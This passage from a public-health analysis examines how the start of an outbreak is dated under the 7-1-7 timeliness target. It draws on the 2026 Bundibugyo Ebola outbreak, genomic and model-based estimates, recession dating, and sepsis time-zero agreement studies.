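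The alternatives need different kinds of extra data:

| Measure | Data needed beyond a plain count of days |
|---|---|
| All intervals | A date for every milestone, from every sector involved |
| Range of delays | Evidence for the earliest and latest defensible starting dates |
| Size at detection | An estimate of all cases present that day, including unseen ones |
| Doublings | The hazard's size at two dates, or its growth rate |
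| Warning time | The date of the harm, plus records of false alarms and harms without a warning |

Simplicity is a strong argument against using all 55 intervals. The 7-1-7 target already separates detection, notification and response, which is enough to find many bottlenecks. A ministry that suspects a particular problem could add one more date, such as the day a laboratory received the sample, without adopting all 11 milestones.

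The argument is weak against ranges, because they leave the target unchanged and add only one date and a short explanation. A minister can still say that an outbreak met the limit, missed it or was too uncertain to score.

Counting days is simple, but that is a weaker reason to use it for slow hazards, because reasonable thresholds can give conflicting results for months. "It doubled twice before anyone noticed" is also easy to remember and describes the problem better. Where people can measure the hazard directly, its size at detection is better still because it needs no starting date. Warning time can be just as simple, as the 13-minute goal shows, but only for harms with a clear date.

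A short interval on any of these clocks doesn't necessarily mean that the response succeeded. In 2018 Uganda detected and reported outbreaks faster than the African region as a whole, but its outbreaks lasted longer. Fieldhouse and colleagues suggest that different definitions of an outbreak's end may partly explain this. They also warn that an interval may reflect the disease more than the people responding to it. For example, field staff who tried the 7-1-7 target on tuberculosis recommended changing the limits to 3-5-7.

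## How later investigation moves the starting date

Under the 7-1-7 target, the clock for Ebola starts when the earliest linked patient first has symptoms, and investigators often find that patient weeks after the outbreak becomes public. In Mubende, tracing earlier cases raised the measured detection delay from 6 days to 40. A donor or ministry can rely on the measured delay only if the starting date doesn't move much, so it matters how far the date usually moves and whether the move changes the result.

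### Backdating in two directions

Backdating moves a milestone to an earlier date because of evidence found later. It can lengthen or shorten the detection delay, depending on which milestone moves. Suppose the first known patient in an outbreak fell ill on 10 March, a clinic first recorded the outbreak on 20 March, and the health office heard about it on 21 March.

| What investigators find later | Detection delay | Notification delay | Emergence to notification |
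|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10 days | 1 day | 11 days |
| An earlier patient, who fell ill on 1 March | 19 days | 1 day | 20 days |
| A nurse's note of 14 March that records a suspected case | 4 days | 7 days | 11 days |
| Both | 13 days | 7 days | 20 days |

If later investigation moves the date of emergence back by *a* days and the date of detection back by *b* days, the delay from emergence to detection changes by *a* − *b* days and the delay from detection to notification grows by *b* days. The total time from emergence to notification grows by *a* days, whatever the value of *b*.

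Without the nurse's note, the outbreak misses the seven-day limit for detection but meets the one-day limit for notification. Including the note reverses both results, and the problem to fix would then be that nobody passed it on.

### The first account of the Bundibugyo outbreak

Bundibugyo virus causes a form of Ebola disease that has no licensed vaccine or treatment. WHO (2026) reports that it received an alert on 5 May 2026 about an unknown illness that was killing people in Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Four health workers there had died within four days. A response team investigated in depth on 13 May.

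The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) points out that this test does not detect Bundibugyo virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa (INRB) identified the virus in eight samples on 15 May, and the health ministry declared an outbreak the same day. By then officials had counted 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

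The earliest patient known to WHO at that point was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April with fever, vomiting and bleeding, and later died in Bunia. Counting from 24 April to the alert gives a delay of 11 days.

Even this date was uncertain. The risk assessment in the same WHO notice dates the patient's first symptoms to 25 April and the laboratory result to 14 May, but gives the gap as four weeks, although the dates are 19 days apart. Bhadelia and colleagues report that a nurse died in Bunia on 24 April. If that nurse was the same patient, the symptoms must have started before 25 April.

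The 5 May alert is also only a proxy for the date of detection. The 7-1-7 target counts the first record in any system, and someone had presumably recorded at least some of the health workers' deaths before WHO heard of them. If 24 April is the correct starting date, a clinic record from 1 May or earlier would put detection within seven days, and the remaining time would count against notification. Such a record may well exist. allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026), a September Deutsche Welle article on the competing start dates, states that residents of Mongbwalu had reported suspicious deaths by the end of April.

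The outbreak grew into the second largest of any Ebola disease. By 22 August the country had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026).

### Deaths and rumours before April

The first possible earlier starting date emerged within a day of the declaration. On 16 May the Congolese Red Cross reported that people in Mongbwalu had been living in fear since 30 March because of a series of deaths. Those who died had symptoms including high fever, nosebleeds and vomiting. The Red Cross linked the deaths to a body that mourners had moved from one coffin to another. Bhadelia and colleagues also mention infections at a funeral, but date them after the nurse's death in April, so the two accounts may describe different funerals or date the same one differently.

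Deutsche Welle notes that nobody can confirm that the virus caused these deaths. If it did, the delay to the alert was at least 36 days, and somewhat longer because the patients fell ill before they died. But if a local health office recorded the deaths at the time as an unexplained cluster, the date of detection also moves to about 30 March, and most of the 36 days become a notification delay. Investigators would have to find out who recorded the deaths, and when, before a ministry could tell whether its problem was late detection or late notification.

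Bhadelia and colleagues went through reports from BEACON, a surveillance programme they help run, and found four unexplained illnesses in the region that looked like viral haemorrhagic fever:

- a suspected Ebola case in Beni, in the Congolese province of North Kivu, on 9 March;
- a death in a village in Kasaï province, reported on 10 March, with similar symptoms in several neighbours;
- a cluster near the Congolese border in Burundi, reported on 30 March, that reached 35 cases and 5 deaths;
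- three suspected cases in South Sudan on 22 April.

Initial tests were negative in three of the four, and nobody published a result for the Beni case. Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any of them belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, and they note that Kasaï is far from the others. Such clusters are common in the region and often go undiagnosed, and hindsight bias can make them look connected, so these four are weak evidence for an early start. They are better evidence that health authorities lose track of patients who test negative for the usual viruses.

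Suppose the outbreak began on 15 February and a laboratory test proves that the Beni patient had Bundibugyo virus. The detection date would move from 5 May to 9 March, and the detection delay would fall from 79 days to 22. Notification was on time, because the health ministry acknowledged the Beni case on the evening BEACON reported it. But the early response, which includes laboratory confirmation of the cause, would have taken at least 67 days instead of the permitted seven. The outbreak would still miss the target, but the worst failure would be in the response rather than in detection.

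### Working backwards from the number of deaths

The figures available at the declaration already made 24 April an unlikely starting date. Growing from one case to 246 takes about 7.9 doublings, so cases would have had to double every 2.6 days to reach that number in the 21 days between 24 April and 15 May. Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues (2026) later estimated an early doubling time of about 10 days in *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*, which puts the first case around 25 February. This date is rough because some suspected cases were probably other diseases and officials had surely missed real ones. If only half of the 246 were real and none were missed, the start moves 10 days later, to early March.

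CDC researchers estimated the starting date more carefully. In *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, published on 5 June, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026) simulated outbreaks that each began with one person infected by an animal. They kept a simulated outbreak if it had its first death by 24 April and reached an assumed number of deaths by 24 May, and they stopped once they had 500. They based their estimate on the starting dates of those 500.

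The assumed number of deaths matters a great deal. By 24 May the Congolese authorities had reported 10 confirmed and 223 suspected deaths, so Mooring and colleagues tried three totals.

| Deaths assumed by 24 May | Median date of the first infection | Middle half of the simulations | Days from the median to the 5 May alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 February | 1 February to 8 March | 75 |
| 100 | 8 February | 21 January to 27 February | 86 |
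| 200 | 29 January | 9 January to 18 February | 96 |

Each doubling of the assumed number of deaths moves the start back by 10 or 11 days, about one doubling time. The same rule gives the gap between two thresholds, *T* × log₂(*k*). An error in the death count therefore shifts the starting date, and shifts it more in a slow outbreak than in a fast one.

Mooring and colleagues summarise their result as a plausible start in mid to late February, which fits only the first row. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), which reviews the same study, gives the end of January to mid-February. ECDC also objects that the model assumes each patient infects about 2.5 others, compared with an estimate of 1.37 for an earlier outbreak of the same virus. ECDC is concerned that the model predicts too many future cases, but a lower infection rate would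 also imply an even earlier start, since a slower outbreak needs more time to cause the same number of deaths.

These are also dates of infection, but the clock for the 7-1-7 target starts at first symptoms, which appear 2 to 21 days later. Someone infected on 19 February would have fallen ill between 21 February and 12 March, so the delay to the alert would be 54 to 73 days instead of 75.

### Dates from genomes

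Viruses collect mutations at a fairly steady rate as they spread. Researchers can compare the genomes of samples taken on known dates to estimate when their most recent common ancestor existed.

*Ebolaviruses, transmission and Bundibugyo* (Pačes and Liegertová, 2026) summarises the date estimates for this outbreak. An early analysis gave a range from late February to late April. A second, on 4 June, gave early to mid-March but was based on only ten sequences. INRB and its partners published the most detailed analysis on 9 July, starting from 139 Congolese genomes. It dates the common ancestor to 8 or 15 March, depending on the model, with ranges from the first days of February into April. It also gives a doubling time of 11.7 days, close to what Ebengo and colleagues found.

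On 10 August, WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Yakub Janabi, told reporters that sequencing showed the outbreak had started in February and that health workers had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid, according to ABC News' *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). CIDRAP's *WHO: Ebola outbreak began in February, deaths near 2,000* (2026) gives mid-February. Pačes and Liegertová found no official transcript. They consider February credible but not established, which seems right, because the best estimate in the published genomic work is March, and February is the early end of the range.

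A first human case in February is compatible with a March date for the common ancestor of the sampled viruses. The ancestor can be later than the first infection because the earliest chains of infection may have died out or gone unsampled. Jijón, Czuppon and colleagues (2024), in *Using early detection data to estimate the date of emergence of an epidemic outbreak*, therefore treat the ancestor's date as the latest possible date for the first infection.

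That reasoning assumes the virus entered the human population once. Hulseberg, Kumar and colleagues (2021) sequenced seven more genomes from the 2012 Bundibugyo outbreak and concluded that animals had infected people several times, in some cases much earlier than anyone had known. When animals infect people more than once, the common ancestor may have lived in an animal before any of the human cases. In *Notes from the Field*, Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues (2026) describe the first sequences from 2026 as consistent with a new spillover from animals, which doesn't rule out more than one.

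Uncertainty about the mutation rate also makes the starting date uncertain. *Clock-like behavior across Orthoebolavirus species suggests alternative evolution of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* reports that the 2026 genomes depart from the rate seen in earlier outbreaks, possibly because the virus had persisted in a survivor or evolved in a different animal species. A starting date estimated using the earlier rate could be off by weeks.

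### What the moves did to the result

| Evidence | When it became public | Possible start | Days to the 5 May alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known patient's symptoms | 16 May | 24 April | 11 |
| Deaths in Mongbwalu | 16 May | 30 March | 36 |
| Earliest unexplained illness in the region | June | 9 March | 57 |
| CDC model with 50 deaths | 5 June | 19 February | 75 |
| Common ancestor of 139 genomes | 9 July | 8 or 15 March | 58 or 51 |
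| WHO's statement on sequencing | 10 August | Mid-February | 79 |

Three months of investigation raised the estimated delay from 11 days to as many as 79, though not steadily, since the start date estimated in July is later than the one estimated in June. The number of days is therefore a weak basis for comparing this outbreak with others. It spread unnoticed for less time than Rwanda's 2024 Marburg outbreak if counted from 24 April, but for about four times as long if counted from mid-February.

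The pass or fail result is more stable because every row is over seven days. Only a record from before 5 May could turn the failure into a pass, and that record would need to be very early if the outbreak began in February or March. In Mubende, where the first estimate was below the limit, tracing changed the result, so a pass should remain provisional for some months.

### Dating an outbreak by simulation

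Where no one can find the first patient, a simulation may be the only way to put a date on the origin. Jijón and colleagues describe a method that needs only case reports and a few facts about the disease. It uses a branching process, a simulation in which each infected person infects a random number of others, as in a family tree:

1. One infected person starts the outbreak.
2. The computer draws the number of people this person infects and the day of each infection. It then does the same for each of them.
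3. Each infection has a fixed chance of becoming a recorded case, after a random delay.
4. The researchers keep the simulation if its daily cases are close enough to the real ones.
5. In each simulation they keep, they count the days from the first infection to the last case in the data, and subtract them from that case's real date.

They repeated this until they had 5,000 matching outbreaks each for the first human infection with SARS-CoV-2 in Wuhan and the first infection with its Alpha variant in the United Kingdom.

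| | SARS-CoV-2 in Wuhan | Alpha variant in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Cases used | 3,072 | 406 |
| First and last of these cases | 10 December 2019, 19 January 2020 | 20 September 2020, 11 November 2020 |
| People infected by each patient, on average | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Chance that an infection is recorded | 15% | 1% |
| Median date of the first infection | 28 November 2019 | 21 August 2020 |
| 95% range | 2 November to 9 December | 23 July to 5 September |
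| Width of the range | 37 days | 44 days |
| Earliest date in any matching simulation | 26 September 2019 | 13 June 2020 |

Both ranges are more than five weeks wide, while the limit for detection is seven days. Most of that width comes from chance in the first few infections. In the Wuhan simulations, a small share of patients cause most of the infections, so the virus may pass between a handful of people for weeks or spread to many people right away. The case counts in January can look the same either way.

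When Jijón and colleagues tested the method on simulated outbreaks with known start dates, the median estimate was within two or three days of the truth, but the ranges widened as they added cases. Matching a long series of daily counts puts less weight on the first few cases, which contain most of the information about the start. Wrong estimates were more often too early than too late.

Estimates can also move later. One team initially dated the first human infection with SARS-CoV-2 to between mid-October and mid-November 2019. After correcting the dates of the first reported cases and removing sequencing errors, it moved the range to between late October and early December. Jijón and colleagues reran another group's study with updated case data, and the estimated date changed substantially.

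A wide range of estimates can still show whether a time limit was met. In the simulations, Alpha spread for 10 to 60 days before the first sequenced sample. If that sample counts as detection, even the shortest estimated delay exceeds the seven-day limit. For Wuhan, the range is 3 to 21 days, so the limit may or may not have been met.

### Delays below zero

When analysts use later data to date the start of a hazard, the date they arrive at can fall after the hazard was detected. This happened in *Increasing situational awareness through nowcasting of the reproduction number* (Bizzotto, Guzzetta and colleagues, 2024), a study of COVID-19 in Italy. Nowcasting means estimating the current situation by correcting for reports that have not arrived yet. The reproduction number is the average number of people each patient infects, and an epidemic grows when it is above 1.

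Bizzotto and colleagues dated the start of an epidemic period to the first of at least three days in a row with a reproduction number above 1. They used data from April 2023, when the records for 2020 and 2021 were complete, and found five such periods that lasted more than 15 days. They worked out when analysts would have noticed each one with the data available at the time. One method waited until about 90% of cases for a given day had arrived, which took a median of 13 days. Nowcasting could also work with 50% of cases, which took a median of 6 days.

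| Start of the period | Delay without nowcasting, 90% of cases | Delay with nowcasting, 90% of cases | Delay with nowcasting, 50% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2020 | 23 days | 20 days | 27 days |
| 22 December 2020 | 16 days | 14 days | −6 days |
| 3 February 2021 | 30 days | 14 days | −4 days |
| 1 July 2021 | 14 days | 13 days | 6 days |
| 15 October 2021 | 13 days | 12 days | 5 days |

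With half the cases, nowcasting would have flagged the December wave on 16 December, six days before it started according to the complete data. This may have been a real early warning, since infections can be about to rise before the average crosses 1, or it may have been luck. The same setting raised a false alarm from 2 July to 13 August 2020 and was the slower of the two nowcasting settings to flag the autumn wave.

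A delay of −6 days arithmetically meets a seven-day limit, but it is better to record it as −6 than as zero, because the minus sign shows that the start and the detection come from different versions of the data. The assessor should also report the number of false alarms beside it, because an office could get negative delays simply by raising the alarm all the time.

### How economists date recessions

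Economists have faced this problem for decades, because a recession develops gradually and its start is visible only in figures that keep being revised. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private non-profit organisation, dates the start of a recession to the month in which economic activity peaked. The committee waits until it has enough data to avoid a major revision later. On 1 December 2008, it announced that activity had peaked in December 2007.

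| Peak | Announcement | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | 25 April 1991 | 9 months |
| March 2001 | 26 November 2001 | 8 months |
| December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | 12 months |
| February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | 4 months |

The wait was shortest in 2020, when the economy collapsed within weeks. In 1991 the recession had already ended when the committee dated its start.

The committee waits a long time so that people can rely on its date. WHO did the opposite in May 2026, when it published a date for the first Ebola patient within a day of the declaration and warned that this was only the earliest case then known. Both approaches make sense, because historians of the business cycle lose little by waiting a year, while a response team needs to start tracing contacts at once.

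Policymakers didn't wait for the committee either, because nobody had made action depend on the official date. The Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2007, and President Bush signed a package of tax rebates on 13 February 2008. The first rate cut came three months before the peak and the rebates about two months after it. Both came before the announcement, so their delays are negative when measured from that date.

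### Freezing the date and publishing revisions

Health ministries could combine the two approaches by using provisional dates during the outbreak, then freezing the date used for scoring at a fixed time afterwards, such as 90 days after the declaration. They would record later evidence in a public list of revisions without changing the score.

A freeze needs a rule about which evidence counts. For the Bundibugyo outbreak, a freeze 90 days after the declaration would have fallen on 13 August. A ministry that accepted only identified patients would have frozen the starting date at 24 April, since in September Deutsche Welle still described the health worker from Mongbwalu as the first known case. One that accepted models and genomes would have had to choose between January, February and March. For the score, the identified patient is the better choice, because others can check the record and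 the date doesn't depend on an assumed number of deaths. But 11 days is then a minimum, and the ministry should publish the estimates next to it. Anyone deciding how to improve surveillance in Ituri should use the estimates, because the evidence points to weeks of spread before 24 April.

The 90 days are only an example. Italy's official reproduction numbers referred to the situation 14 days earlier, and Bizzotto and colleagues found that about 90% of cases had been reported within those 14 days, so the cut-off was well chosen. A ministry could set its own cut-off by finding how long it took for the starting date to stop moving in nine out of ten past outbreaks.

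Freezing every outbreak's data at the same age also makes comparisons between years fairer, because investigators have had time to find earlier patients in last year's outbreaks but not in last month's. Without this freeze, if tracing adds an average of 10 days to each delay during the first year, a ministry that compares new outbreaks with old ones will see a false 10-day improvement.

One objection to freezing the date is that the score may then rest on a date everyone knows is wrong. If investigators had found the earlier patients in Mubende only after the freeze, Uganda would have kept a pass for an outbreak that had spread for 40 days. The list of revisions partly addresses this if the ministry publishes the revised delay as prominently as the score. A freeze also removes some of the penalty for thorough investigation, since patients found after the deadline no longer turn a pass into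 a fail. But it gives officials a reason to delay tracing until after the deadline, so an outside body should be able to reopen a score when the evidence was available earlier and nobody looked.

Economic statisticians already keep this kind of record. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis runs a database called ALFRED that stores old versions of official figures, so researchers can look up which figures were available to policymakers on a given day. An outbreak database could do the same with one line for each change to the starting date, giving the old date, the new date, the evidence for the change and the day that evidence became available.

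## Whether assessors agree on the date, and who gains from it

Two people can read the same outbreak records and choose different starting dates. They may disagree about whether a disease is endemic, which patients belong to the outbreak, or what counts as detection. If such disagreements are common, a country's score depends partly on who filled in the form. If those people also gain from a short delay, the score may be biased as well.

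### Confusion over dates in Thailand

*Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation of the 7-1-7 target so far. It covers 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025, two-thirds of them single cases. For the 1,299 events with the necessary dates, the median detection delay was 0 days, and 85% met the seven-day limit.

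Regional health staff pieced the dates together from surveillance entries, investigation reports and laboratory results. In interviews, some said they didn't understand the terms. One asked whether the "detection date" is the day a patient's symptoms start or the day the patient goes to hospital. Another said the manual didn't make clear which events met the endemic criteria.

For a non-endemic disease, the 7-1-7 Alliance's rules do answer the first question: the symptoms mark emergence, and the hospital's record marks detection. Suppose a patient falls ill on 1 March and a hospital records the case on 6 March:

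| Date entered for emergence | Date entered for detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First symptoms, 1 March | Hospital visit, 6 March | 5 days |
| First symptoms, 1 March | First symptoms, 1 March | 0 days |
| Hospital visit, 6 March | Hospital visit, 6 March | 0 days |

Only the first row is correct, and both mistakes make the delay zero. The Thai median of 0 days could therefore reflect fast detection, these mistakes, or both. The median was 5 days for dangerous and emerging diseases, such as Ebola and MERS, and 0 days for respiratory infections. Staff may have been more careful with the dates of rare diseases, or common infections may be easier to spot.

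Eight consultants with training in epidemiology checked the data for every event in the study, whereas in routine work at least a quarter of events are checked. They probably caught many errors. But a reviewer who can see the date already entered may be inclined to accept it, so these checks are weaker evidence of agreement than two separate readings would be. Watakulsin and colleagues do not report how many dates the consultants changed.

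For extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, Thai staff date detection to the day a patient tests positive for ordinary tuberculosis, but they notify the authorities only after a bacterial culture shows the resistance, which takes another 3 to 12 weeks. Ten such cases missed the one-day limit for notification. Watakulsin and colleagues propose starting the notification clock at the culture result instead.

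Suppose a patient falls ill on 1 January and tests positive for tuberculosis on 5 January, and a culture result showing drug resistance arrives on 2 March. If the hospital notifies the authorities that day, the proposal gives a detection delay of four days and a notification delay of zero. The eight weeks between the two results count towards neither. This is fair to staff, who can't report resistance before they know about it. But a ministry would need to record the laboratory wait separately, or the figures would omit it.

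### Complete dates in Liberia and South Sudan

Liberia's records are much more complete. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* (Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues, 2026) found all the main dates for 134 of the country's 138 events over the same 18 months. The median detection delay was 6 days, and 97 events met the limit.

One official can fill in every date without a second official looking at the records, so a complete set of dates does not show that assessors agree on them. The study does not test whether another assessor would have chosen the same dates. It also leaves out four outbreaks, mainly because severe laboratory delays prevented staff from applying the target. Counting all four as failures would lower the share of events that met the full target only from 43% to 42%, but a country that left out more of its slowest outbreaks could improve its score considerably.

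Missing dates are a bigger problem in South Sudan. In *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* (Lako, Thon and colleagues, 2026), officials could apply the target to only 9 of the 25 outbreaks before the country adopted it, but to all 9 afterwards. Two of these 18 still lacked a date of emergence or detection. Records for animals were the weakest, with a notification date for just one of five outbreaks. The median detection delay fell from 15 days to 6 after adoption, but 16 earlier outbreaks are missing from the comparison, so it is hard to say how much detection improved.

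The two countries also define outbreaks differently. Liberia's guidelines call for an alert at one suspected case of mpox, while South Sudan treats a non-endemic disease as an outbreak after one confirmed case. If officials date detection by these definitions, only South Sudan's delays include the wait for laboratory confirmation, so the two countries' medians of 6 days may measure different things.

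### Different clocks in the five-country study

Comparisons between diseases have a similar weakness. In the five-country study, Bochner and colleagues found a median detection delay of 6 days for viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, and 38 days for vector-borne diseases such as dengue, which insects and similar animals spread. The median for all 41 events together was also 6 days.

Some of this gap may come from the choice of when to start the clock. If officials classified a vector-borne disease as non-endemic, they counted from the first patient's symptoms instead of from when an alert level was reached. In the malaria example, these two starting points are at least two weeks apart.

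The choice of clock could also make the gap look smaller than it is. If officials did count the vector-borne outbreaks from an alert level, those diseases had been spreading for even longer than 38 days. The published results group events by disease and not by the rule for emergence, so readers can't tell which rule produced each figure. There were also only five vector-borne events, with delays from 3 to 133 days. Future studies should publish the rule used for each event and compare events dated by the same rule.

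Government officials responsible for detecting and responding to these events chose the dates themselves. Bochner and colleagues warn that this may have introduced desirability bias, a tendency to give answers that make one look good. They suggest that teams can reduce it by sticking to the definitions and focusing on what caused delays.

Two raters matched each obstacle to a standard list of health system capacities and settled disagreements by discussion. This was not done for the dates. A test of agreement between raters was planned for later work, but the results do not appear to have been published, and the studies from Thailand, Liberia and South Sudan include no such test.

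In the study of 81 Ugandan outbreaks, one researcher extracted the dates. Fieldhouse and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation may have biased the dates, although this researcher had earlier taken part in exercises in which three people checked their readings of outbreak reports. When sources gave conflicting dates, the researchers used the one in the Ugandan government's reports. This rule is consistent, but it means that the government's speed was measured with its own dates whenever sources disagreed.

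### Sepsis in American hospitals

Sepsis care in US hospitals provides better evidence on whether trained people can agree on a time zero. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. It can develop over hours in someone who is already ill, so it often has no obvious starting point.

Since October 2015 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, has required hospitals to report how quickly they treat severe sepsis, under a measure called SEP-1. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, staff have three hours from time zero to complete a first set of steps, including taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics, and six hours for further steps in some patients. A case passes only if staff complete every step that applies.

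The clock starts when a patient's record shows all of the following within six hours:

- a note that a clinician suspects or has confirmed an infection;
- at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a temperature above 38.3°C or a heart rate above 90;
- at least one sign of organ failure, such as low blood pressure or a high level of lactate in the blood.

Time zero is when the patient meets the last of the criteria for severe sepsis or when a clinician notes that the patient has it, whichever comes first. In an example from the Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program (2023), a patient meets the criteria at 13:00 and a physician writes down the diagnosis at 14:00, so time zero is 13:00.

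Even with these rules, the abstractors who extract data from patients' records have to use judgement. Suppose a patient has a fever and a fast pulse at 12:00 and a high lactate level at 13:00. A doctor writes "possible pneumonia" at 12:30 and "treating for pneumonia" at 15:00, and a nurse gives antibiotics at 16:30. An abstractor who accepts the first note as a suspected infection sets time zero at 13:00, so the antibiotics are half an hour late. One who considers the first note too vague sets it at 15:00, so the antibiotics are on time.

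*Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates* (Rhee, Brown and colleagues, 2018) tested agreement on 80 randomly selected cases from three teaching hospitals. The hospital's official abstractor and two clinicians read each case independently.

| Largest difference allowed between the three | Cases in which all three agreed |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 29 (36%) |
| 1 hour | 47 (59%) |
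| 3 hours | 54 (68%) |

Agreement to the minute is a strict standard, but in 26 of the 80 cases the abstractors did not agree even within three hours, the whole time allowed for the first set of steps. One pair of times was 11.6 days apart.

Agreement was much worse when sepsis began later in a hospital stay. All three abstractors agreed to the minute in 25 of 55 cases that began in the emergency department or on the day of admission, but in only 4 of 25 that began afterwards. For these later cases, abstractors may have to search dozens of notes, some copied from earlier ones, and decide whether an organ problem is new or chronic. Assessors of an endemic disease similarly have to separate something new from a background of illness. This suggests that agreement on outbreak dates could be worst for gradual hazards, though nobody seems to have measured it.

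The disagreements also changed how many cases passed. The official abstractors passed 19 of the 80 cases, or 24%. The strictest clinicians at each hospital passed 9, or 11%, and the most lenient passed 15. Time zero was probably not the only reason for these differences, since abstractors can also disagree about whether staff completed a step.

Rhee and colleagues summarise agreement on the pass or fail result with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

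κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters here because most cases fail. If two abstractors each passed a random 20% of cases, they would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of them. The three abstractors had a kappa of 0.39, which Rhee and colleagues class as poor. With pass rates of 20%, that corresponds to agreement on about 80% of cases, compared with the 68% expected by chance.

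A larger study, *Inter-rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle, Severe Sepsis/Septic Shock* (2018), compared local abstractors with a lead abstractor on 580 cases in one group of hospitals. They agreed on every relevant item in 67% of cases, with a kappa of 0.40. They disagreed most often about when severe sepsis began (60 cases).

In outbreaks, as in hospitals, a detailed written rule doesn't guarantee that assessors will agree. These percentages don't apply directly to outbreaks, though, because outbreak assessors only need to find the right day, but they often have worse records than a hospital, where machines and staff record times to the minute.

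A similar test for outbreaks would be fairly cheap. Several assessors could independently date the same 50 outbreaks and record which rule for emergence they applied. Researchers could then separate disagreements about the rule, which a better manual might fix, from disagreements about the evidence. They should also report how often the disagreement changed a pass into a fail, since a difference of three days hardly matters if the delay was 40 days.

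### Who gains from the choice

The sepsis studies give mixed evidence on whether institutions favour themselves. In Rhee and colleagues' study, the hospitals' own abstractors passed more cases than the clinicians. The abstractors may have favoured their employers, but they also had more experience with the rules than the clinicians, who had received one hour of training.

The larger study provides a better test because the lead abstractor reviewed cases from every hospital. This central review raised the average pass rate by 1%, whereas it should have lowered the rate if local staff had systematically scored their own hospitals too generously. But for individual hospitals, the change in a month's rate ranged from a 49% decrease to a 40% increase. Small samples explain some of these swings, since a typical hospital contributed about 16 cases a month and each case moved its rate by about 6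 percentage points. The study therefore shows a lot of error but little sign of bias in one direction.

Both studies used cases from 2016, and hospitals now have more to gain from a late time zero. SEP-1 is now part of Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which links payments to performance (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025, *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*). Compliance averages about 49% and varies widely between hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Some of that variation may come from differences between abstractors rather than differences in care.

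In outbreak control, the clearest perverse incentive is the penalty for thorough investigation. Suppose two districts have identical outbreaks that began on 1 March, and both detect them on 20 March. One traces cases back to a patient who fell ill on 15 March and stops there, so its recorded detection delay is 5 days and it meets the target. The other keeps looking and finds the patient who fell ill on 1 March, so its recorded delay is 19 days and it misses the target.

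Tracing early patients clearly affects the score, since it raised the measured delay in Mubende from 6 days to 40. This could plausibly discourage investigators from tracing, but none of the studies of the target shows a team cutting its search short to protect a score. Investigators also have a strong reason to trace early patients during an outbreak, because those patients' contacts may still be spreading the disease. The temptation to stop early is probably greater once the outbreak is over, when finding an earlier patient can worsen the score but can no longer prevent infections.

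Freezing the date for scoring reduces this penalty for late discoveries, but a team that searches hard before the deadline can still be penalized. A ministry could also record whether investigators know how the earliest patient caught the disease. If the patient had contact with an infected animal, the search has probably reached the start of the outbreak. If the source is unknown, there is probably an earlier case, and a pass based on that patient should count for less.

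Authorities can also influence their scores by setting the alert level that starts the clock. This follows from the arithmetic, as the malaria example showed. Another way is to choose the dates in a self-assessment, which Bochner and colleagues raise as a possible source of bias but did not measure.

Offices can also look better by leaving out dates. In Thailand, 827 of the 1,435 events had all the dates needed to score the full target, and 410 of these (50%) met it. The success rate would have been 29% if every event with missing dates had failed, and 71% if every one had passed. There is no evidence that Thai staff left out dates to hide failures. They blamed scattered records, duplicate data entry and the need to telephone local offices for missing details. But a donor that rewarded the success rate among scored events would give every office a reason to be careless with the records of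 its slowest responses. Publishing the number of unscored events beside the success rate would make it harder to look better this way.

### Using the target to learn and to rank

Defenders of the target can reply that its main purpose is learning, which doesn't require perfect dates. In a Thai pilot project, officials reviewed a delay in detecting an outbreak of diarrhoea in a camp. They found that aid workers there had been contacting local health staff through the wrong channels, and introduced new rules for sharing data.

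Liberia's results support this defence. Staff there recorded 542 obstacles to detection, notification and response, including 331 where the target was met. A health office can evidently learn from an outbreak without knowing whether the target was met.

Assessors can still learn from dates that are sometimes a few days early and sometimes a few days late, because the common causes of delay will stand out across many outbreaks. But if they all date emergence to the hospital visit, the count will leave out the time patients spend at home. In Thailand, that would hide the most common obstacle to detection, patients' delay in seeking care. Thai staff still recorded this obstacle 227 times, so their notes on causes may be more dependable than their counts of days.

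Disagreements over dates affect rankings much more, especially when each place has only a few outbreaks. Liberia's River Gee county had three events, with detection delays of 2, 12 and 21 days, so it met the limit in 33% of cases. If another assessor dated the start of the second event five days later, the figure would be 67%. The county's rank on this measure would therefore depend heavily on a single judgement.

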